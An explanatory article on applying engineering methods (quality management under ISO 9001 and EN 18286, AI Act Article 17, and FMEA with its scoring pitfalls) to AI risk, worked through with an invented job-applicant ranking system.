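# Engineering-based approaches to managing risk in AI systems

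## What makes an approach to AI risk an engineering approach?

Engineering-based approaches to AI risk treat an AI system as a product, and try to prevent it from harming people by using the methods engineers already apply to machines, medicines and ordinary software. These methods include quality management, failure analysis, reliability statistics, control of design changes, and inspection against a standard. Since about 2020, software researchers, quality engineers and standards committees have proposed applying them to machine learning, in which a computer derives its behaviour from example data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It isn't obvious that the methods will work there, since each assumes things about products that may not be true of a trained model.

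In a hypothetical case, a company receives 20,000 job applications a month, far more than its recruiters can read. A trained model scores each application, the system ranks them by score, and the recruiters read the top tenth, which leaves 18,000 applications a month that no person reads.

### Hazard, harm, failure and control

The basic vocabulary comes from product safety. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrotechnical counterpart (IEC) set it out in *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm.

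That definition of harm is too narrow for the ranker, because an applicant who loses a job to a bad score has suffered no injury or property damage. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, in a draft of May 2026, widens the definition to include interference with fundamental rights, whether or not the person knows of it. That last clause matters here because hardly any rejected applicants will know what the ranker did. If the model has learned to score people lower for a gap in their employment, that tendency is the hazard. The harm occurs when a qualified applicant with such a gap loses her chance at the job because nobody reads her application.

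A failure is an event in which a system does not do what its specification says it should. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues explain that a fault causes an error, which is a wrong internal state, and that a failure occurs when the error reaches the user. If the ranker's file reader skips the second page of some CVs, the bug is the fault, the truncated record is the error, and the undeserved low rank is the failure. Many errors never cause a failure. For example, a CV that lists only hobbies on its second page may still be ranked correctly without it.

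ISO 31000, ISO's general guideline on risk management, defines a control as any measure that maintains or modifies risk. For example, the recruiters might read 200 randomly chosen applications a month from the 18,000 they would otherwise ignore. The glossary entry in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Control* includes ISO's warning that controls may not always have the effect people intend or assume. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the controls are in place.

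### Two senses of risk

In product safety, risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The EU's AI Act defines it in almost the same words, as the European Commission's *Article 3* shows. ISO/IEC break the probability down into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and people's chances of avoiding or limiting the harm, as when a warehouse worker jumps out of the way of a forklift. A system that ranks applicants does badly on the last of these because applicants can't avoid a score they never see.

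ISO 31000 defines risk differently, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the railway agency reproduces this definition under *Risk*. The effect can be good or bad, and in practice the objectives are usually those of the organisation managing the risk.

The difference matters when someone has to decide what to fix first. Suppose that 300 applicants a month have an employment gap and would rank in the top 2,000 if a recruiter read every application. The ranker puts only 120 of them there, so recruiters never read the other 180 applications. A qualified applicant in this group therefore has a 60% chance of harm, and the losses come to 2,160 a year. The company is almost unaffected, because another 180 applicants who are nearly as good take the empty places, the recruiters still read 2,000 applications, and the vacancies fill on time.

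Suppose a second fault takes the ranker offline for two working days every month. Applicants wait two days longer for an answer, recruiters sit idle, hiring falls behind, and managers complain. Someone who ranks problems by their effect on the company's objectives will put the outage first and the employment gaps near the bottom, while someone who ranks them by probability and severity of harm will reverse that order.

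The two orders can converge. If the company fears a discrimination suit, or makes fair treatment one of its objectives, the employment gaps move up its list, but how far depends on how much it fears a suit or values fair treatment. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, identifies "fundamental differences" between the two tasks and finds that existing international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations using AI.

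The product sense also has a weakness, because there is no standard measure of how severe it is to lose a chance at a job. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a project of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University, starts from the problem that the word "risk" implies a calculation, while fundamental rights call for a qualitative judgement.

### Quality, reliability and safety

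Quality, reliability and safety are different properties, though people often use the words interchangeably. ISO defines quality (in the definition the railway agency gives under *Quality*) as the degree to which a thing's characteristics fulfil requirements. Reliability is the probability that a system performs its stated function for a stated time under stated conditions. ISO/IEC defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what counts as tolerable depends on society's current values. A product can have perfect quality and reliability and still be unsafe, because those two are judged against written specifications, while safety depends on what happens to people.

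In a column for Communications of the ACM, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson gives the example of a gun that is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall, but safe to fire only in the desert. The ranker's safety also depends on how it is used. If the recruiters read all 20,000 applications and used the ranking only to decide the order, the same scores would do little damage. The harm comes from combining the scores with the rule that nobody reads below the top tenth, so an engineer who tests the model alone will miss it.

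Leveson argues that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, and that testing can show only that software is consistent with its requirements. None of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen over 40 years came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. Her claim is probably too strong as a general law. She relies on cases she has seen herself, and she always traces flawed logic to inadequate requirements, so it's hard to see what would count as a counterexample. Her count isn't needed to support the weaker claim that a wrong specification can do great damage even when nothing malfunctions.

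Health systems used a commercial tool to pick patients with complex needs for extra care, and the tool predicted each patient's future medical spending as a stand-in for need. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were less likely to be chosen than white patients with the same level of need, because unequal access to care had kept spending on them down. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisits their analysis. The tool predicted costs equally accurately for both groups, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025). An engineer who checked its forecasts against actual spending would have passed it. A better prediction target would have raised the Black share of the patients chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, a result that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized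 Health Care Service* also reports.

The ranker could go wrong in this way if its makers train it to predict whom past recruiters invited to interview. If those recruiters passed over people with employment gaps, a ranker that predicts their choices perfectly will pass over them too.

The health-care tool did not fail under the narrow definition, since it predicted costs as specified. Avižienis and colleagues would allow calling this a failure, because they also count cases where the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The narrow definition is the one that lets engineers count failures, and *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site that proposes reliability engineering for AI, uses a similar one, underperformance against the functionality that the developers initially defined. But a system can have zero failures by this definition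 even if its developers chose the wrong target, so somebody has to examine the specification separately.

### What the engineering proposals share

Engineering approaches begin with a defined product, such as one version of the hiring ranker with its training data, its file reader and its rule about the top tenth. An engineer can test, release and withdraw that version, whereas "our use of AI in hiring" is too vague to test.

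An engineering approach also states an operating envelope, meaning the users, inputs and conditions for which someone makes a claim about the system. For the ranker, it might be applications in English, for office jobs, in one country. Engineers learned the need for this through failures. Leveson recalls guidance software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket but led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5. *Dependable AI*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, likewise treats use outside the intended context as a source of uncertainty that developers should quantify.

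The proposals also call for written acceptance criteria, which engineers set before the test. In Fraunhofer IESE's process, a system must meet defined acceptance and release criteria before it is released. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, similarly requires providers (roughly, the companies that develop a system and market it under their own name) to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk. It doesn't specify acceptable levels of risk, so a provider could set criteria that are objective but far too lenient.

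An engineering approach also records evidence. CEN-CENELEC want a risk management file, the set of records that the whole process produces, so that an outsider can see what the provider tested. When something goes wrong, engineers are supposed to correct the cause. For example, if an applicant was ranked too low because the file reader dropped her second page, they should repair the reader for everyone after her rather than only move her up the list.

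Without any of this in place, a company could still have an AI ethics policy, a committee and a training course, and it might even behave responsibly, but it wouldn't be doing engineering in the sense these proposals intend.

### How a trained model differs from an ordinary product

*Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems* (Santhanam, 2020), a June 2020 paper from IBM Research, was the first to put much of this together for machine learning. Santhanam starts from the premise that AI is software, that other programs call it through ordinary interfaces, and that people can expect of it what they expect of any other component. He then examines seven activities of software quality management, including handling requirements, defects, changes and tests, and concludes that machine learning affects all of them.

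The first difficulty is specification. In ordinary software, engineers document or at least understand at design time which inputs should give which outputs, and any departure from that is a defect. A trained model has no such specification because its behaviour comes from the data; no one at the company wrote a rule about employment gaps. Debugging is also harder because, as Santhanam points out, the cause of odd behaviour may lie in the model, the data or both.

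Outputs are also probabilistic, in the sense that the model is right only at some rate and its makers accept some wrong answers in advance. Some models, though not all, can also give the same application a different score each time. Santhanam gives the example of an image recogniser that occasionally labels a cat as a dog, which the statistics of the method allow. He sees no simple way to decide whether this is a defect.

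Suppose a panel of recruiters reads all 20,000 applications and picks the best 2,000, and the ranker's top tenth contains 1,700 of them. The top tenth then also includes 300 applications that the panel didn't pick. The ranker matches the panel on 19,400 of 20,000 applications, or 97%, but it misses 15% of the panel's choices. None of the 300 omissions is clearly a bug by itself, so the specification has to apply to the rate of omissions rather than to each output. If it allowed the ranker to miss at most 10% of the panel's choices, for example, this ranker would fail.

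The last difference is that a model's inputs drift, even though the model file doesn't wear out as a bearing does. Suppose the ranker learned, from letters people wrote by themselves, that fluent prose goes with careful work. If most applicants then begin to use chatbots, nearly all the letters are fluent, and fluency no longer indicates careful work, although nobody has changed the code. For Santhanam, this makes quality management a task that ends only when the system goes out of use. It is partly a difference of degree, since the Ariane software also met conditions its designers had not planned for. But the ranker can meet new conditions at any time, while a rocket's guidance software meets them when somebody builds a new rocket.

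### Trustworthiness and the call for measurement

By 2021, most official discussion of AI risk used the term "trustworthy AI". Under the European Commission's guidelines, as Fraunhofer IESE summarise them, a system should comply with the law, adhere to ethical principles, and be technically and socially robust. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was then preparing an AI risk management framework, had a longer list: accuracy, explainability and interpretability, reliability, privacy, robustness, safety, security, and the mitigation of harmful bias.

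Some of these properties are much easier to measure than others. Accuracy is measurable if there are right answers to compare with. A tester can check robustness by changing the layout of a CV and seeing whether its rank changes. Bias is measurable once someone has decided which difference between which groups matters, but that decision isn't itself a measurement. Explainability is harder to measure, since an explanation that satisfies an engineer may mean nothing to a recruiter. An auditor can check accountability by confirming that a named person is responsible, but this doesn't show that the person does the job.

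Even the easier items on the list, such as accuracy, are harder than they look. Accuracy corresponds to one of more than two dozen attributes in the ISO software quality model that Santhanam uses, and he warns that a neural network's high confidence in an answer doesn't necessarily mean low uncertainty. The Joint Research Centre doubts that standards can prescribe accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system. If they can't, each provider would have to choose its own and justify the choice.

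In August 2021, Greg Hutchins of the firm Quality + Engineering responded to NIST's request for public comments. In *Response to NIST AI Risk RMF*, Hutchins (2021) objected that the AI standards then in preparation had few or no trustworthiness attributes that anyone could measure, audit, verify or validate. He wanted NIST to include measurable attributes and map AI risk to ISO 31000. He also wanted a version of the plan-do-check-act loop for trust. In this quality management routine, people plan a change, make it, check the result against the plan, act on the difference and start again.

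Both documents are proposals that describe what the engineers wanted but offer little evidence that it works. Hutchins sent a short letter, mostly in bullet points, with no worked example. Santhanam calls his own paper "an early glimpse" and describes the supporting tools as mostly research prototypes.

Hutchins's request for ISO 31000 is a little surprising, because it would tie an engineering proposal to the organisational sense of risk. It also shows why a document's authorship is a poor guide to its approach. ISO publishes the guideline that defines risk by an organisation's objectives, and it co-wrote the guide that defines risk by harm. A standards committee also wrote the European draft on AI risk management, on which DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) invited German comments until 11 November. The draft covers an AI system through its whole life and expressly leaves out "managing risk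 faced by organizations".

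## How does a quality management system work for AI?

Testing the hiring ranker once, before release, isn't enough. Somebody has to be responsible for the test, keep its results, check what the company buys from suppliers, and act when an applicant complains. A quality management system (QMS) is the set of documented responsibilities, procedures and records an organisation uses to do this work, so that its products meet requirements. The usual model is ISO 9001. Brunato's *ISO 9001:2026 Published on September 16, 2026* calls it the world's most widely adopted standard of its kind and describes the new edition as "an evolution, not a revolution". DNV's *Revision of ISO 9001 progressing to final stage* lists more emphasis on quality culture and ethical behaviour among the changes.

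### The loop in ISO 9001

ISO's *Quality management systems* (2025) describes ISO 9001 as a standard for organisations that need to show they can consistently provide products that meet customer and legal requirements, and that want to increase customer satisfaction. Its requirements are generic, so they apply to a bakery as much as to a software company. ISO 9001 therefore can't specify how accurate a ranker should be, only what an organisation has to do about the accuracy figure it chooses.

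The parts fit together in the plan-do-check-act loop, which Hutchins wanted NIST to adapt for trust in AI. In the planning stage, top managers write a quality policy, a short statement of the organisation's commitments, and turn it into measurable objectives. The hiring company's policy might promise every qualified applicant a fair chance of having their application read. One objective might be that the ranker misses at most 10% of the applicants a panel of recruiters would have picked. The managers also assign responsibilities, so that a particular person has to explain why the ranker missed 15%.

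The next stage is to do the work under controlled conditions. Each controlled document has an approved current version, so that two engineers don't test the ranker against different pass marks. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Documentation requirements* separates procedures from records, which are evidence that people carried out the procedures. The organisation also has to control its suppliers, because a bought component can spoil a product as easily as one made in-house.

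Checking includes ordinary measurement, internal audit and management review, which are all among the core clauses of ISO's *Quality management systems* (2026). In an internal audit, someone independent of the work compares what people do with what the procedures require. Under ISO's draft auditing guideline (2025), the organisers set the audit's objectives, scope and criteria, choose the auditors, and have them review the documents before the audit begins. An auditor of the ranker would ask for the last release's test results, but she wouldn't normally read applications and judge the scores herself. In a management review, top managers look at audit findings, complaints and measurements together and decide what to change.

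The last stage is acting on the results of the checks. A nonconformity is an unmet requirement, and a corrective action is a change that removes its cause.

### One complaint, followed to its cause

Suppose the company built the ranker itself, and a bookkeeper complains that it rejected her for a job she had done for twelve years. ISO 9001 focuses on customers, who in this case are the recruiters. But CEN/CLC JTC 21's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft European quality standard for AI, defines a complaint as any statement that an AI system breaks a regulatory requirement or causes harm, so the bookkeeper can make one. A clerk logs her complaint with a date and a number and sends it to the manager responsible for the ranker.

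An engineer looks up which version scored the application and opens the stored record, which contains only the first page of a two-page CV. The written specification requires the file reader to extract every page, so the missing page is a nonconformity. The engineer enters it by hand and scores the application again, and the bookkeeper moves from 6,400th place to 900th. A recruiter now reads her application. A company without a quality system might well stop after correcting this one case.

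The engineer next measures the extent of the problem by comparing the page counts of the original files with those of the stored records. The reader has been dropping pages since 1 January, in about 1,200 of the 20,000 applications each month, which has left 3,600 damaged records. With their missing pages restored, 240 of these applications would have reached the top tenth. The recruiters can still read the 80 from March, because those vacancies are open, but the other 160 applicants have lost their chance.

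The company then looks for the cause. The CV-reading software drops the second page of CVs with a certain two-column layout, which the engineer can patch in an afternoon. But the fault arrived in a supplier's update that the company installed without testing, because its procedure required acceptance tests for new models but not for bought software. Unless the company changes that procedure, the next bad update will get in the same way. So it adds a rule that no supplier update goes live until the new version has extracted every page from 500 stored CVs in varied layouts. It also checks whether any of its other systems use the same software.

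Over the next three months, the engineer repeats the page count and finds nothing missing. An internal auditor then asks for the test results of the two updates installed since the new rule. One has none because someone installed it late on a Friday. No applicant was harmed, but the rule had failed, so at the management review the managers decide to have the software refuse any update without a test result. They also make the monthly page count a permanent objective. These decisions start the next round of planning.

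The steps in this invented case follow the draft European standard from CEN/CLC JTC 21, which requires a provider to react to a nonconformity, deal with its consequences, determine its extent and causes, look for similar cases, and review whether the corrective action worked. The weakness in this case is that the process depended on a complaint. Only one of the 3,600 affected applicants complained, and she did so only because her rejection was so implausible. The committee therefore also requires providers to gather information from users and, where appropriate, from the system's logs.

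### What Article 17 requires of a provider

Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a documented quality management system (QMS). The Act lists high-risk uses in Annex III, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* includes hiring among its examples of high-risk use. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (2026), by Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli of BSI, the British standards and certification body, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for Annex III.

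The article's first paragraph lists thirteen items. *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter post by adamleonsmith, describes them, and *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the international law firm CMS, matches them to clauses of the draft standard. The right-hand column below applies them to the ranker.

| Item | What the provider needs | What this could mean for the ranker |
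|---|---|---|
| (a) | A strategy for complying with the law, including how to handle modifications | A list of the rules that apply, and a person who decides whether a new version needs a fresh assessment |
| (b) | Procedures for design, design control and design verification | A written requirement for each important property, approved before release |
| (c) | Procedures for development, quality control and quality assurance | Reviews of code and data, with a record of what engineers changed as a result |
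| (d) | Tests before, during and after development, at a stated frequency | A comparison with the recruiters' panel before each release and every quarter, against a fixed pass mark |
| (e) | Technical specifications, including standards | A list of the standards the company follows, with reasons wherever it uses its own method |
| (f) | Data management | Records of where past applications came from, who labelled them, which ones engineers removed, and when the company deletes them |
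| (g) | The risk management system under Article 9 | A file that covers hazards such as the low scores for employment gaps |
| (h) | Monitoring after release | Checks on logs and feedback for as long as the ranker is in use |
| (i) | Reporting of serious incidents | A procedure for reporting unlawful discrimination to the authorities within 15 days |
| (j) | Communication with authorities, customers and others | A contact who can answer a regulator's request for documents |
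| (k) | Record-keeping | Test results and decisions that someone can find years later |
| (l) | Resources, including security of supply | Enough recruiters for the panel, and a plan for losing the supplier of the file reader |
| (m) | An accountability framework | Named managers and staff who answer for each item above |

Data management is the part of an AI quality management system that an ordinary quality system is least likely to have. In a factory, inspectors can reject a bad batch of raw material on arrival. Training data determines how the ranker behaves, but inspecting the file would not show that its labels record past recruiters' preferences instead of competence. CEN/CLC JTC 21 requires documented processes for collecting, labelling, filtering, storing and destroying or archiving data, but its data management clause is largely a list of these operations, many in the words of the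 Act. It leaves the detail to separate standards on dataset quality and on bias.

Under the draft, someone in a specific role must oversee the risk management system and the approval of risk controls, while top managers keep responsibility for making the whole quality management system achieve its intended results. A provider that outsources work remains responsible for it, so the hiring company couldn't answer the bookkeeper by blaming the supplier of the file reader.

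The second paragraph of Article 17 makes the quality management system requirements proportionate to the provider's size. The draft standard doesn't turn this into lighter rules for small firms, and the annex that matches its clauses to the Act marks the paragraph as "Not covered". According to adamleonsmith, the drafters tried to avoid requirements that would be unsuitable for small companies, but a firm with five employees would still have to cover all thirteen items.

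### EN 18286 and its definition of quality

CEN-CENELEC published the finished standard, EN 18286:2026, in the summer of 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to help companies comply with an EU law.

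According to the published scope, as given in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the standard is primarily for organisations that supply high-risk AI systems or put them into service. The October 2025 draft lacked this sentence. Naderi and colleagues also point to a note, in the version that went to the final vote, under which "provider" means the provider of a high-risk system. The slides they showed have clause numbers, such as 8.9 and 9.7, that don't exist in the October draft, so the committee evidently rearranged parts of the text. The topics in BSI's contents list closely match the draft's. The clause numbers and requirements below are from the draft.

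Clauses 4 to 7 and clause 10 deal with the organisation, covering its compliance strategy, documents, top managers' duties, planning, staff competence, communication and review. Anyone who has worked under ISO 9001 would recognise most of this. Clauses 8 and 9 deal with each AI system. Clause 8 runs from intended purpose through requirements, design, testing and data to documentation, and clause 9 covers use, suppliers, changes, monitoring, incidents and corrective action.

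Under clause 8, the company writes down the ranker's intended purpose, for example to order applications for office jobs in one country. It then translates the law into requirements for the ranker, covering accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, transparency, human oversight, data and record-keeping. These requirements must be complete, unambiguous, testable and consistent with one another. Engineers turn them into specifications and verify that the ranker meets those specifications, using limits stated in the test plan. Before putting the ranker into service, the company must also validate it by showing that the requirements were adequate for the intended purpose.

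The company keeps two sets of records. The first describes the quality system, covers all the company's AI systems, and is written for auditors and authorities. The second is specific to each AI system and includes its technical documentation, test results and instructions for use. CMS expect authorities to also ask for supplier evaluations, training records, change logs, incident files and the minutes of management reviews. Clause 9.1 requires each version of the system to be traceable to its documentation, and the draft recommends linking each version to its components and datasets as well. In the bookkeeper's case, the engineer used this link to find out which file reader had handled her CV.

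Internal audit is a core element of ISO 9001, but no clause of the CEN/CLC JTC 21 draft requires a provider to carry one out. The draft does define internal audit and includes audit results among the things a management review should consider. In the bookkeeper's case, an auditor discovered the untested update.

The largest departure from ISO 9001 is in the definition of quality. ISO counts customer expectations among the requirements that determine quality. The committee removed "degree of" from ISO's wording and added "regulatory", so that quality is defined as a set of characteristics that fulfils regulatory requirements. According to a note, quality here concerns compliance with the AI Act.

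The European definition covers the applicant because the regulatory requirements protect her health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas a customer-based system could leave her out if the recruiters were happy. But it also seems to make quality all-or-nothing. If two rankers both comply with the Act, but one misses 5% of the panel's choices and the other misses 15%, the first could have higher quality under ISO's definition, while both have the same quality under the European one.

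### The comparison with medical devices

EN 18286 resembles ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical device makers, more closely than it resembles ISO 9001. Naderi and colleagues find that its clauses 8 and 9 most resemble ISO 13485 and European product law, while its organisational clauses most resemble ISO/IEC 42001, the general management standard for AI. They reason that the AI Act is structured as a product law, so a purely organisational standard can't satisfy Article 17 on its own. ISO 9001 requires general control of production, whereas product law requires someone to show that a particular device or ranker meets its requirements before release and continues to meet them afterwards.

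Article 17 allows a company that already complies with ISO 13485 to build the AI requirements into its existing quality system instead of creating a second one, and CEN/CLC JTC 21 recommends doing so. CMS recommends that such a company add controls for data governance, monitoring, serious incidents and consultation about fundamental rights. It also warns that the company should align its definitions of hazards, acceptable risk and incidents, or staff may have to follow conflicting controls. For instance, a hospital that buys an AI system for reading scans might find that an event is reportable under one set of rules but not the other.

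Medical device makers can often trace a hazard to an injury that a doctor would recognise, but AI systems can cause harms that no doctor could diagnose, such as a lost chance at a job. AI developers can therefore adopt the device makers' procedure more easily than their judgement of which harms are serious.

### Finding the cause in a trained model

The bookkeeper's complaint was relatively easy for engineers to resolve because the fault lay in ordinary software. "Find the cause and remove it" would have been much harder to follow if she had instead received a low score for a three-year gap in her employment. European drafters require a provider to determine the cause but give little guidance on finding it inside a model.

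Santhanam lists where defects can occur in a machine learning system. The developers may have chosen the wrong task, such as predicting past interview invitations instead of competence. The labels may be wrong, or the data may include too few people with long employment gaps for the model to learn from. The training data may also differ from the job applications now arriving. An open-source library used to build the model may have a bug, or the model may have fitted accidental details of its training examples.

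Testing the model on slices of the data can help narrow this down. Santhanam takes this approach from work by Barash and others. Splitting the ranker's 300 omissions by employment gap shows why it helps.

- Applicants with a gap: 180 missed out of 300, or 60%.
- Applicants without a gap: 120 missed out of 1,700, or about 7%.

The overall rate of 15% doesn't show that the failure is concentrated in one group. The engineer can see from the slices where to look, but not whether the labels, the data or the choice of task caused the failure.

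Santhanam also describes tests that use knowledge of a network's internal structure. Neuron coverage, for example, measures how much of the network a set of tests activates, much as programmers measure which lines of code their tests run. High coverage would mean that the tests had activated most of the ranker's network, but the ranks could still be wrong.

Even when the engineer has found the cause, fixing the model can affect more records than fixing the file reader. Repairing the file reader changes the text of the 1,200 damaged records and leaves the other 18,800 unchanged. Retraining the model on better labels may change every record's score, and could lower the scores of another group that nobody was monitoring. Retraining in response to one complaint therefore requires a full new round of testing before anyone can call it effective.

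### Does a consistent procedure give a good model?

The main objection to a quality management system is that it guarantees a consistent procedure but not a good product. A company could set a poor pass mark, test every version against it, file the results, hold its reviews on time, and still deploy a harmful ranker. The objection is essentially correct about ISO 9001 on its own, which sets no target for a ranker to meet.

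Product requirements can supply the target that a quality management system lacks on its own. EN 18286 is an improvement in this respect because it requires a provider to derive product requirements from the AI Act, including those for accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The provider's test plan must include numerical limits or another verifiable measure, so a company with no pass mark would not meet the standard.

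But the company still chooses the limit, and this ranker would pass if the limit were 15%. Even a stricter overall limit wouldn't reveal the 60% figure for people with employment gaps. To catch that, someone has to suspect that the group matters and then set a separate limit for it.

This should happen during validation, which checks whether the requirements themselves were adequate. CEN/CLC JTC 21 use recruitment as their example and call it "essential to consult workers and workers' representatives" about which effects to investigate. A union representative might well ask how the ranker affects people returning from parental leave. However, under the clause itself, the provider only "should consider" consultation, so a company could skip it and still conform.

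The draft also narrows what counts as a requirement. ISO's usual definition covers requirements that are stated, obligatory or generally implied, but the committee removed "generally implied". If neither the law nor a written requirement obliges the ranker to treat employment gaps fairly, a low score for a gap isn't a nonconformity and doesn't trigger the corrective action procedure. The complaint could still be handled under the clause on new and emerging risks, if whoever reads it recognises a risk.

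The target depends on the law, so providers outside the high-risk rules need to declare their own for certification to mean much. In a slide presentation, Naderi and colleagues at BSI, which sells certification, judged about 47% of EN 18286's clauses fully assessable for such a company and another 37% usable with reinterpretation. The remaining 16%, the regulatory core, lose their content. Naderi and colleagues write that unless the company declares what it is measuring itself against, certified quality "collapses toward an empty statement" and only the method remains useful. The declared baseline would have to include the limit for applicants with employment gaps, because no regulator will supply it.

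## How do engineers find, rank and record the ways an AI system can fail?

The hiring company learned about its missing pages from a complaint, after 160 applicants had lost their chance. Engineers use failure analysis to try to find such faults before they cause harm. The best-known method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists how each part of a system can fail, why, and with what effect. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, traces it to a US military standard from 1949. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, and hospitals now use it too.

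### Working through an FMEA

A team does the analysis because no one person knows the whole system. For the ranker, the team might include an engineer, a recruiter and an employment lawyer. They begin by drawing the system's boundary, which here should include the file reader, the model and the rule about the top tenth, because low scores would look harmless if the team left out the rule.

Next the team writes down each part's function and asks how that function could go wrong. The file reader's function is to extract all the text from a CV. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied FMEA to image generators and sorted failure modes into loss of the function, partial performance, overshooting and unintended behaviour. The file reader could extract nothing, drop the second page, add text from another applicant's file, or mistake a hobby for a job title.

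For each failure mode, the team looks for causes and effects. Barsalou points out that the same event can be a failure mode, a cause or an effect, depending on which part of the system the team is analysing. For example, a dropped page is a failure mode of the file reader but a cause when the team analyses the ranking. The team also notes how the company would currently detect the problem.

Then come three scores from 1 to 10. Severity (S) rates how bad the effect is, and occurrence (O) how often the cause arises. Detection (D) rates how hard the failure is to catch, so 10 means that the company would almost certainly miss it. This scale is easy to get backwards. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, give 10 to the failures that people are most likely to detect, though their 2023 paper has it the right way round. The product of the scores is the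 risk priority number:

RPN = S × O × D

It runs from 1 to 1,000, and the team usually deals with the highest numbers first.

Suppose the company scores a failure's occurrence as 2 if it happens once every three to five years, 7 if monthly and 10 if daily. It scores severity as 4 for a delay, 8 for a lost chance at a job, and 10 if that chance is lost through plainly illegal discrimination. All the scores below are invented.

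| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing detection | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model scores applicants with employment gaps too low | Probably labels that copy past recruiters' choices | Nobody reads 180 good applications a month | Panel comparison that doesn't separate this group | 8 | 10 | 9 | 720 |
| Ranker goes offline for two working days | Overloaded server | Applicants wait longer and recruiters sit idle | Load monitor that usually gives a warning | 4 | 7 | 3 | 84 |
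| Retrained model puts people who mention a disability near the bottom | A badly labelled batch of data | Recruiters read almost no applications from this group | Release test that compares this group with everyone else | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |
| File reader drops pages | Faulty supplier update | Good applicants rank too low | Monthly page count | 8 | 2 | 3 | 48 |

In the last step, the team gives each action an owner and a due date, and scores the row again once the work is done. The company has already done this for the dropped pages. Before the bookkeeper complained, it had no test for supplier updates and no page count, so the row would have scored perhaps 8 × 4 × 9 = 288.

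Severity stayed at 8 throughout, and severity ratings usually don't change. In their quick reference guide *FMEA*, Moore, Weber and colleagues (1997) expect severity to change only if the team eliminates the failure mode. Otherwise, lowering it requires a design change. Barsalou describes a university that worried about the cost of renovating its new housing, and cut the severity from 7 to 3 by planning interior rooms whose layout it could easily alter. Having the hiring company's recruiters read every application would likewise lower the severity, because a low score would delay an applicant by only a few days.

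### Why multiplying the scores misleads

The table gives the monthly outage (84) higher priority than a model that excludes disabled applicants (80). Most people would find that order odd, and the arithmetic behind it is unsound.

The scores are ordinal, which means that they only give an order. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, compares such scores to school grades and points out that multiplication isn't defined for them. A ranking based on multiplied scores can depend on how the levels happen to be numbered, so it gives the company little information about risk. For example, if the company called its worst severity level 12 instead of 10, the order of severity would stay the same, but the disability row would come to 12 × 2 × 4 = 96 and overtake the outage.

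Krisper also objects to the detection score because good detection lowers the RPN without making the hazard any less severe. This objection is only partly fair, because a release test that catches a bad model before any applicant encounters it does prevent harm. But the score also treats a monthly page count as detection, even though the count finds the damage after it has begun.

The same problems affect risk matrices, the coloured grids that assign a priority to each combination of frequency and severity ratings. Cox (2008) analysed their mathematics in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

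Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. On a US military risk matrix, both arguably get the top frequency rating, so severity determines the risk rating, which is high for the ten-pound leak and medium for the one-ounce leak. But the one-ounce leak spills 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, over five times as much as the ten-pound leak.

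Risk matrices do worst when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, as with the outage and the disability failure. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for such risks because they can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. This pattern is quite common, according to a post on the blog Eight to Late (2009).

### Repairing the ranking

The simplest fix is to consider severity first. Moore and colleagues prioritize failure modes with a severity of 9 or 10, and treat better detection as the last option. This puts the disability failure first, but it also gives lower priority to the employment gaps, which harm 180 people every month despite a severity of only 8. A company should therefore use the rule to identify failures it must not ignore, without assuming that the others can wait.

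The car industry's answer is the action priority table, which the American and German industry groups AIAG and VDA published in their joint handbook in 2019. SAE International's FMEA standard, *J1739*, introduced it in 2021. Users look up the three scores in the table to find a high, medium or low priority. Severity counts most and detection least. A high priority requires either an action or a written reason why the current controls are enough. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of scores and found that 3,199 had a high priority, while 5,141 had an RPN of at least 100, a common cut-off. Companies that act only on high priorities would therefore have fewer failures to address than companies that use that cut-off.

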